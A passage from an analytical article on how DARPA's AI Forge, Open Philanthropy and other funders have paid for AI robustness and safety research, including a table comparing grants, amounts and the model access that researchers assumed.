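When DARPA launched the program, its manager, Matthew Marge, said that companies are good at building and selling very large models and the computing systems behind them, while universities are good at deep, foundational research and at training people. He thinks risky research that needs both scale and sustained work on a government problem is hard to do in either place alone.

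This account of cooperation is reasonable, but it comes from the person whose job is to promote cooperation, and it leaves out the academics' independence. DARPA tells companies that joining can give them credibility in national security and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Companies have useful knowledge to contribute to verification tests, but they shouldn't have much control over tests that their own models must pass.

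#### Progress by late 2026

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its June request for information, which allowed only one per university. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge said the responses would inform a call for abstracts and then a first Pitch Day, when teams present their proposals.

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the selection process. It sends universities' submissions to a governing council, which chooses the teams for Pitch Day and then the winners. On August 26, the program's page on GovSignals, a government-contracting platform, listed 129 participating institutions, no open challenges and no active projects. In late October, DARPA still said it would establish the forum of universities, companies and agencies, although it had planned a summer launch. Its program page mentioned no awards.

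A delay of a few months is normal for a program with this many partners, but it matters more here because DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. A project designed around the June list could be addressing an outdated challenge by the time the money arrives.

### Did the money suit outsiders?

The table compares the main allocations. The amounts, recipients and subjects come from the funders and grant records. The access assumed for each allocation is partly inferred, unless a funder stated it.

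| Program | Period | Amount | Recipients | Robustness problem | Access assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's university grants | 2021–2022 | $5.7 million | 12 academics | Mostly adversarial robustness in general | Researchers' own models (inferred) |
| Open Philanthropy's call | 2025 | About $40 million planned, for 21 areas | Academics, nonprofits and others | Unprompted misbehavior, backdoors, robustness of single models | Full weights for backdoors and forgetting; varies for the rest |
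| Grant to FAR.AI | From September 2025, for three years | $28.7 million | One nonprofit | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Safety Fund | From 2023 | More than $10 million to start with | Outside researchers, including FAR.AI | Not separated from other safety work | Varies |
| AI Forge | From 2026 | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | US universities | Five challenges, from poisoning to measurement | Frontier models and computing power, promised |

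Most of this money went to problems that researchers had enough access to study. Without needing a lab's permission, academics in 2021 could study adversarial examples on models they had trained, and applicants in 2025 could study backdoors on models they had downloaded.

The early grants look weaker when judged by whether outsiders could solve the problems, since image classifiers are still vulnerable. But some grantees did important work on language models soon afterwards. Kolter's team found the suffix attack, and Wagner worked on Meta-SecAlign. The grants may have paid for some of that work or for the students who did it, but the grant pages predate the results, so they don't show whether this happened. If it did, a funder looking only at progress on image classifiers would seriously underestimate what its money had achieved.

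AI Forge takes the opposite risk. Its problems are closer to those developers face, and several would be very hard to study without frontier models. If the companies provide good access, academics could run experiments that none of the earlier grants could have paid for. Otherwise, a university will have one year and a large budget to work on a problem it can't properly test.

Independent checking of deployed products is the least visible item in these budgets. Open Philanthropy preferred to fund research on accidental misbehavior over research on deliberate attacks, and AI Forge emphasizes new defenses and standards developed with the companies. FAR.AI's general funding probably helps pay for its leaderboard, but FAR.AI also tests models for developers, so a funder wanting a fully independent check would have to pay for one separately.
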